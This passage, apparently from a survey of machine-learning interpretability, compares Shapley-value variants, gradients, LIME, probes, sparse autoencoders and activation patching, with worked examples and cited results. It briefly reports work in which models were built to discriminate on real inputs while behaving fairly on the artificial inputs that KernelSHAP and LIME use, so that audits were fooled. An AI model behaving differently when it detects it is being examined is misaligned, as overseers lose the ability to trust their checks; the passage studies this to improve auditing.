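An exact calculation is also difficult in practice, because with d features it needs the conditional distribution for each of 2ᵈ sets of known features. Analysts have to estimate these distributions with further models, which may have errors.

The unconditional version avoids all this, but it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which a third feature is the product of the first two. Overwriting the first two but not the third produces records in which the third is no longer their product. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. The model was not trained on such records, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, but that output still counts towards the explanation.

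In the savings example, two models can give every real applicant the same output and still have opposite explanations, because the unconditional values also depend on outputs for applicants who don't occur in the data. Both models output 1 for people with high savings and high income and 0 for people with neither, and these are the only real applicants. Let a be the output for low savings with high income, and b the output for high savings with low income. For an applicant with high savings and high income, the unconditional values are (1 + b − a)/4 for savings and (1 + a − b)/4 for income. A model that scores only savings has a = 0 and b = 1, so savings gets all the credit, while a model that scores only income has a = 1 and b = 0, so income gets all of it.

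Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to know. The conditional values are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models, so they cannot show a bank which of the two it owns. The bank needs to know this if it expects applications from high earners without savings. A regulator who asks how the bank has treated its actual applicants may not need to know.

KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, relies on artificial inputs, which is certainly a weakness when the model's owner has something to hide. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones. KernelSHAP's explanations made these models look fair.

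Rozenfeld nonetheless thinks the conditional version is more seriously flawed, because it is unsound in principle, whereas the other version's impossible inputs are a practical difficulty caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the conditional values are the average of two sets of causal values, one calculated as if the first feature caused the second and the other as if the second caused the first. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version equates correlation with causation. The algebra is correct, but the criticism applies only to someone who presents the conditional value as an effect, since a Rung 1 statement describes an association without implying what causes what.

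Rozenfeld also reports that other researchers have proposed a compromise, using the unconditional version to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to be "true to the data". Researchers still differ in which version they use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also works with conditional values, but calls the choice "not a settled matter" and notes that much recent methodological work uses the unconditional version. For models built from decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting unconditional values by default and discussing conditional ones where the correlation between features is structural, for example because one column is a function of another.

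### Causal Shapley values

Neither version answers the applicant who wants to know what difference a higher income would really make. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third value function for questions of this kind:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The formula looks like the one Janzing and colleagues use, but the do-operator acts on the features in the world rather than on the model's inputs. If we set a person's income, their savings change to whatever extent income affects them, and the model receives both values. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop the separation between true features and inputs. Keeping it would give no credit to a root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, and they argue that people do not assign causes that way.

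They illustrate the idea with bicycle rentals. The season affects the temperature, and a model predicts rentals from the temperature alone. Two days are both 13 °C, one in winter and one in autumn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average temperature is 12 °C over the year, 4 °C in winter and 14 °C in autumn, and that the model adds 10 rentals for every degree above the yearly average. It then predicts 10 more rentals than average on both days.

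| Version | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Causal, averaged over both orders | −40 | +50 | +10 | 0 |
| Causal, season always first | −80 | +90 | +20 | −10 |

The unconditional version gives the same explanation for both days. The causal versions take into account that 13 °C is mild for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Setting the season to winter before setting the temperature lowers the expected temperature by 8 degrees and the prediction by 80. Setting the season after the temperature changes nothing, so the average over the two orders is −40.

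The bottom row uses only the order in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the two causal versions depends on the context, since people sometimes spread responsibility over a chain of events and sometimes assign it to whatever started the chain. Their method also splits each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from putting the feature's value into the model while the other features stay as they were, and the indirect effect comes from how the other features respond. In this example, the season's contribution is entirely indirect.

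All of this requires a causal model of the world. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that produce identical data on two features, with a prediction model that uses only one of them:

- The unused feature causes the used one, as season causes temperature.
- The used feature causes the unused one. Their example is a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and makes no use of temperature.
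- A third factor causes both, as a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea.
- Each affects the other, which is the more common view of obesity and sleep apnoea.

The unconditional version gives the unused feature no credit in any of the four cases, and the conditional version gives it the same share in all four. Only the causal version distinguishes between the cases, giving the unused feature credit when it affects the used one, and none when the used feature affects it or a third factor is responsible for their association. In the hotel example, the conditional version gives temperature some of the credit for the occupancy forecast, although a heatwave in January would not change the season.

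The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that no amount of data on the features alone can determine the right causal structure, so someone has to supply it from prior knowledge. Kumar and colleagues, writing about a related method that restricts the order of the features, consider this dependence a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out explicit causal assumptions only brings in implicit ones. Rozenfeld seems to be right where claims about the world are concerned, and readers can at least dispute an explicit assumption. Recourse, meaning advice on how to obtain a different decision, also requires some causal knowledge. But even causal Shapley values explain only the model's output. They could show how a pay rise affects an applicant's score, but not whether it would make the applicant more likely to repay.

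### Which system the claim is about

Distinguishing the model from the world helps resolve an apparent contradiction about where attributions belong on the ladder. Joshi and colleagues class the evidence from gradient-based maps, SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model around one input) as all associational, because "no intervention on the data-generating process occurs". Janzing and colleagues call the unconditional form of SHAP's Shapley values interventional.

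The data-generating process is whatever gives people their incomes and savings. Running a model on an edited record changes nobody's income, so it provides no evidence about the effects of income in the world. Janzing and colleagues would agree, since they say explicitly that they mean only the technical system of inputs and output. Within that system, however, editing a record is an intervention. Joshi and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the same paper, where their reference table for the ladder places on Rung 2 the question of how a language model's output changes when someone changes the prompt. Overwriting the income field of a credit model is the same sort of act. Joshi and colleagues' label is therefore right for claims about the world, but too low for unconditional Shapley values as claims about the model.

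For conditional values the label is right in both cases, because the rung depends on the estimand rather than on how the software works. A program that estimates a conditional average may also run the model on invented records, which it draws to resemble real people with the known values, but the result is still an estimate of the average output among such people. Joshi and colleagues themselves ask researchers to name the estimand before anything else.

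| Version | What the value function averages over | Claim it can support | Value for income in the savings example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | People who share the known values | Rung 1: which inputs go with which outputs | 1/4 |
| Unconditional | Everyone's records, with the known values typed in | Rung 2, about the model | 0 |
| Causal | Everyone, after a change to their real circumstances | Rung 2, about the world and the model together, if the causal graph is right | 1/4 if income determines savings; 0 if savings determine income or a third factor determines both |

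A quick way to find out what a method measures is to ask what a score of zero would mean. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort notions of importance this way in *Null importance*. A score of zero can mean that the prediction function does not depend on the feature, that the feature has no statistical association with the outcome, that it adds no information once we know the other features, or that setting it to a different value would not change the outcome.

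In the savings example, the function uses only savings, but its output is also strongly associated with income. Savings adds no information for anyone who already knows the applicant's income. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the features a function does not use are the same as those that add no information if the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature is fully predictable from the others, and some smoothness conditions hold. Two features that are always equal violate the second condition, and strongly correlated columns in real data come close to violating it.

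### Gradients and LIME

Other attribution methods also describe the model, but they involve different changes. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input moves slightly and the others stay fixed, so it describes the effect of a very small intervention on that input at that point.

A feature can be important even if its gradient is near zero. Sarpong and Commey give the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 its slope is only about 0.03, but raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.99. Integrated gradients solves this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, which recovers the full 0.99. The result depends on the baseline. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), each feature gets 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1 if it is (1, 0). Both attributions are correct because they are for changes from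 different baselines.

LIME generates variations on an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. Because LIME changes the inputs, its attributions also describe how the model responds, and the objection about impossible inputs applies to them too. Slack and colleagues produced misleading explanations from LIME in the same way they did with KernelSHAP.

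Joshi and colleagues also object that sensitivity at one input, which such methods measure, does not show how a model behaves in general. To show that, a researcher would have to specify a change to the inputs and average its effect over a stated range of cases. Some maps may have a more basic problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that certain gradient-based maps hardly change when random weights replace a network's trained ones, so such maps can reveal little about what the network has learned.

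### Naming the value function

The methods often disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They advise against treating this as proof that some of the methods have failed. A disagreement is real only if it remains after one checks that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then rules out approximation error. Raskutti and colleagues likewise warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same kind of irrelevance.

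Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. Under the fourth item, authors should state which value function they used or, for methods such as LIME, how they generated the variations. Without this, Sarpong and Commey write, "the Shapley value of feature i" is underdetermined. In the savings example, it could be 1/4 or 0.

Complying can take as little as a paragraph, as in the sample entry for a credit-risk model. The entry lists the 14 columns used as features, identifies the attribution values as unconditional, and gives the reference group as 1,000 records from the training data. It also includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the unconditional values understate their joint effect. The entry has no causal graph and doesn't need one for a claim about the model, but an author would have to add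 one to tell applicants how a higher income would affect them.

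## What probes and learned features show about a network

Feature attributions relate a model's output to its inputs. A neural network computes layers of activations between the two. A language model, for example, computes hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word at every layer, and nobody chose what those numbers represent. Probes and sparse autoencoders are two common tools for interpreting them. Both analyze recorded activations without changing the network, so they give Rung 1 evidence about it.

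### What a probe's accuracy estimates

A probe starts with a property that people can label, such as whether a word is a noun. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the network on labelled text and record the activation h for each word at one layer.
2. Train a small classifier g to predict the label z from h, leaving the network's own weights alone.
3. Try g on text that it has not seen.
4. Compare its accuracy with what one would get by always guessing the most common label.

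The probe's accuracy estimates P(g(h) = z), the probability that the probe labels a word correctly in text like the test text. This probability depends only on how activations and labels occur together. If it is high, the property can be read from the activations, but the information may still be there when it is low, in a form that this type of classifier can't pick up.

Probing does not test what the network does with an activation. For example, the bank's model from the last section bases its score on savings alone. If that model were a network with two internal activations, one equal to savings and one equal to income, a probe could read income off them perfectly, although income does not affect the output. The probe would succeed even if we deleted the income activation, because savings and income always match in the records and the probe could use savings instead.

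In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a probe may predict refusal from one layer's activations even if that layer does not compute refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both these activations and the refusal, as in the common-cause model.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe is also a trained model, so it may have learned the task by itself. Even if the activations only identify the word, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "of" is a preposition. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard collection of sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only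 by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual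 words.

Other researchers soon criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags drops substantially when the activations come from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, a measure that also counts how hard the labels are to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, nevertheless still presents control tasks as the baseline. These refinements better measure what can be read off the activations, but they don't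 address whether the network uses that information.

### Removing the probed information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and checking how the network's predictions changed. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. First they trained a linear probe for a property and deleted from the activations the directions the probe used. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the stripped activations to the layer that predicts the word. Because deleting any directions might do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

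Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
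| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase from BERT's activations far more often than guessing would, yet removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did a great deal of harm, much more than random deletion. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small number for estimating a correlation. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 directions in the activations, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive.

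In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random deletion. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random deletion. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter slightly when the word is hidden. Earlier layers may also have used them, but these runs could not test that because they removed the information only from the last layer.

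Removal can also make a network seem to use a property it doesn't use, by taking out something else that goes with that property. To guard against this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the stripped network and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, which suggests that losing the label information caused most of the loss of accuracy. But this control would fail for the bank's network. Savings and income match, so removing everything that predicts income also removes savings, and the score collapses. Giving income back restores the score because income now stands in for savings, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network had been using income.

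Elazar and colleagues call their method counterfactual, but it measures the average change in accuracy after someone alters the activations, which is a Rung 2 quantity on Pearl's ladder. Because the experiment intervenes on the network, it can, unlike a probe, provide evidence about whether the network uses information in its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Unlike probes, which can find only concepts that someone has labeled, sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers turned to them because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions, which researchers call features (these are different from the input features of the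 last section).

It has two parts, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as follows:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec, in proportion to those strengths. The result x̂ should be close to x. Training minimises

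‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Some versions, called TopK, have no penalty and simply keep the k strongest features.

A low reconstruction error can't by itself single out one set of features. Leave the constants b aside and write D for the decoder's matrix. For any invertible matrix M,

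Dz = (D M⁻¹)(M z)

We can remix the feature strengths with an invertible matrix M and use a new decoder that reverses the remixing, and every reconstruction stays the same. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for French text, with strength a and direction d₁, and another for legal text, with strength b and direction d₂. It reconstructs the activation as a d₁ + b d₂. A second autoencoder could produce the same sum with one feature of strength a + b and direction d₁, and another of strength b and direction d₂ − d₁. But its first feature is active on any text that is French or legal, so a researcher who examined its features would describe the same network differently.

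Sparsity helps to choose between the two versions, because a legal text in English needs one active feature in the first and two in the second. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general result for codes with as many features as dimensions, where at most k features, fewer than the total, are active at once. The only invertible remixings that keep every such code equally sparse are those that reorder or rescale the features. But a dataset may not contain every such code. If all the legal texts in the data are French, both versions use the same number of features on every text, so counting active features can't separate them.

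In practice, autoencoders have many more features than the activations have dimensions, so even a fixed set of directions may allow several codes for one activation. Hillar and Sommer show that the features are still unique, up to order and scale, if no two sparse codes produce the same activation and the data cover the possible combinations well enough. Having k + 1 random examples for each possible set of k active features is enough. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, which is small by current standards, that is more than 10⁹⁷ examples. Far fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

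Training an autoencoder for sparsity can also produce the wrong features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with room for nine features could instead learn one for each combination, and a blue square would then activate only one. The reconstruction is equally good and the code is sparser, but the network itself may treat colour and shape separately.

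### Whether different autoencoders find the same features

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They counted two features as similar if the angle between their directions was less than about 45 degrees (a cosine above 0.7). Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no similar feature in the smallest, which had 768. The share is sometimes quoted as a third, and the summary of *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*, an earlier forum post by two of the researchers, Bussmann and Leask, gives 35%, but the counts in the post also come to 43%. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 cut-off somewhat arbitrary, but it tracks a real difference, because 628 of the 657 features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions when added to it one at a time.

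The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed information. Leask and colleagues found a different problem with larger ones, which is that many of their features are compounds. When they trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, a feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. They doubt that any size gives a complete list of basic features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task.

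Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the network, data and size fixed and changed only the random starting values. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two autoencoders shared 42%, and across nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not appear in another training run. However, agreement depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Those trained with an explicit sparsity penalty agreed more than the TopK kind, and Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features were similar between autoencoders of equal size on GPT-2.

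In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features failed to reappear across runs. A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and the network's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Together, the unstable features filled much the same region of the activation space in each run, but each run divided that region into different features, as the remixing argument would lead one to expect.

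Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions, though recovery may be better or worse on real activations.

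### Feature descriptions on random networks

An autoencoder's features have no names, and there are too many to inspect by hand. Researchers usually show a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask for a description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether a high score on this test shows that the network has learned something (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). As Adebayo and colleagues had done for gradient-based maps, they compared trained networks with copies that had random weights. They trained autoencoders on both versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the two versions overlapped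 in the largest model, but the trained version did better in the smallest, as an earlier study of one-layer networks had also found.

A random network can score well because it still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. A feature that responds only to the word "percent" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about percentages. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by feeding in new random numbers each time a word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

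In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders capture only what a random network contains. But their result means that the score can't show that training put a concept in the network. The score shows that a description predicts when a feature is active, which is a Rung 1 fact.

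Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, using a trained network but holding parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on feature descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of how well single features match known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

### When association is enough

A Rung 1 claim is enough for some purposes. Suppose a company wants to detect harmful requests with a probe on a model's activations. If the probe is accurate on the kinds of requests the company will use it for, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. But the probe may fail on unfamiliar data. For example, a probe that reads income from the savings activation works only while income and savings are correlated. It gives the wrong answer for high earners without savings, and its accuracy on the old records doesn't reveal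 this. The company therefore needs fresh labelled examples more than a theory of how the model works, although the theory might help it guess where the probe will fail.

Learned features can be useful in the same way, even if another training run would have produced different ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Claims about what a network lacks are harder to defend. Some researchers have hoped to confirm, for example, that a model will never lie by listing all its features. A list that changes with the starting values used in training can't support that conclusion, because another run might find a relevant feature that the first one missed.

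Such a claim would need features that are both unique and complete, and several theoretical results give conditions for uniqueness. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder recovers the true features and no others in the extreme case where almost never more than one is active at a time. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness theorem that holds even when the number of features is unknown. In that case, the theorem identifies the smallest set that fits.

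In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove a result that allows for imperfect reconstruction. Roughly, two training runs will give nearly the same features and strengths if the reconstruction error is low, the features that occur in the data have sufficiently distinct directions, and those features occur in varied enough combinations. The last condition fails if the legal texts are always French.

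Nelson and colleagues also measured agreement between two runs by matching their features and calculating what share of the features active in either run were active in both. On artificial data, their most elaborate design reached 99.7%. On activations from Pythia 160M, it reached 38%, slightly less than the 40% of a standard TopK autoencoder, while a simpler variant that allows negative strengths reached 63%. They consider agreement between runs a "bare minimum". It is necessary for both runs to have found the network's true features, but it doesn't guarantee that they have.

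## What changing a network's activations shows

Probes and sparse autoencoders leave a network as it is. To find out what an activation does, researchers overwrite it partway through a run and let the later layers compute as usual. In the ladder's notation this is do(a = v), where a is the activation and v is its new value. The main methods choose v in different ways:

- Activation patching takes v from the network's run on a different input.
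- Ablation sets v to a constant, usually zero or the activation's average over some set of inputs.
- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d, so that v = a + αd. Researchers use it to push a model towards some behaviour, such as refusing a request.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains patching with an example from grammar. After "The manager", a language model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The managers" the reverse. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", stores the activation of one component, and then runs the model on "The manager" with the stored activation in place of the original. If "are" becomes more likely, the component affects the choice of verb. Over many such pairs, the average effect is

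E[ m(x, do(a = a(x′))) − m(x) ]

where x is the prompt, x′ is the prompt that supplies the activation, and m is some measure of the output. This is a Rung 2 quantity, and researchers can measure it directly.

The effect depends on v, so two researchers who ablate the same component can get different results. According to Mueller, researchers generally regard zero as a poor choice unless it is the activation's default, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

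### The name-completion circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used such interventions to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. They measured the output by the logit difference, the natural logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 (odds of about 35 to 1) over 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

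GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one word's position to another's. To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang and colleagues patched each one with its activation from a matching sentence about three unrelated people, with no name repeated. They changed only the head's direct contribution to the output and blocked its influence through other heads, a technique they call path patching. Patching most heads had little effect, but patching three of them greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others raised it.

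The three heads mostly drew on the position of the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads drawing on a single name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Working backwards, they found four heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. The whole circuit has 26 heads.

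To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. With only the circuit's heads working normally, GPT-2 Small kept 87% of its logit difference.

This result supports a precise claim about the average effect of one change to the network on one measure of its output, for sentences built from 15 templates. People often want to conclude more from such results.

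### Necessary parts and unique mechanisms

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of GPT-2 Small's name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads and suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, produced them. To show that a component is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher has to remove it and see the behaviour fail. If the behaviour survives, the component may still produce it in normal runs, since a backup can take over when the component is removed.

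Showing that a circuit is the *only* mechanism is harder still. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network. If the circuit contained everything relevant, both should do equally badly. Both did when the heads were chosen at random or when whole classes of heads were removed. But when the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the results differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The network therefore has ways of completing the sentence that the circuit omits.

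A high score for the whole circuit did not reveal this. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and some others, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, whereas the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. All these experiments also left intact the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's activations separately. Removing any one MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all the MLPs after the first left the network unable to do the task.

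The parts included in a circuit also depend on which output researchers measure. Mueller describes a circuit that Marks and others found for continuing numbered lists in the small language model Pythia 70M. Nothing led into the circuit's feature for the next item in a sequence, because their method kept only parts that measurably affected the final prediction. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the output and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

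Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. They called a circuit perfect if it still computed XOR without error after they removed all other units and connections. The network contained 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

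Some of these circuits presumably differ only by a spare unit or connection, so the total may exaggerate the number of truly different explanations. But the network also fits different algorithms. One can compute xor as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and swapped activations between runs to see where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

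The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. The problem might be milder in large language models, since nobody can list all their circuits, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it is milder should show why.

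An explanation can therefore go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to claim that a network uses a property on the grounds that a probe can read it. This is a Rung 2 claim with only Rung 1 evidence, and an intervention can supply what is missing. The second is to claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism on the grounds that it works on its own. This claim already has Rung 2 evidence, but other mechanisms fit the same evidence, and more experiments of the same kind may never rule them out.

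Joshi and colleagues also note that a question's place on the ladder shows what kind of evidence it needs but doesn't guarantee that the evidence gives a single answer. Yet their table of common overclaims describes the problem with circuit discovery as a gap between a Rung 3 aim and Rung 2 evidence. The xor networks suggest that Rung 3 evidence would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight, so they could compute what a network would do on any input after any intervention. They still could not say which algorithm it was running, because several met their criteria. To get a single answer, they would have needed a stricter definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm.

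### Directions that seem to carry a concept

Researchers also use patching to argue that part of an activation represents a concept. Since a concept may correspond to a direction, they patch only the activation's component along that direction. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and others, finds such a direction by starting with an arbitrary one and adjusting it until patching along it changes the output the way changing the concept should.

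*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, the three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always 0.

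When the input is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and when it is 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We can instead patch along the direction midway between the first two units, moving the first run's hidden values along it until their component in that direction matches the second run's. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. But this patch uses the difference between the runs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive.

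Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, information that Wang and colleagues' circuit relies on. They looked in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly, and in the residual stream after that layer. The residual stream is a running total that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit.

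| What they patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part is the part that makes no difference to the next step of the computation (for the residual stream, to the name movers). In the MLP, removing it takes away most of the effect, although it cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP even makes the right name slightly more likely. A researcher who saw only the 46.7% could easily have concluded that this MLP stores the order of the names. But the effect was modest. Patching the direction in the MLP made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream.

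A successful patch is not enough to show that something represents a property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists three conditions from the philosophical literature. The candidate must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the candidate must be able to misrepresent the property. The direction in the MLP carries information about the order of the names, and patching along it changes the answer. But the network barely uses that information in normal runs, so the direction fails the second condition.

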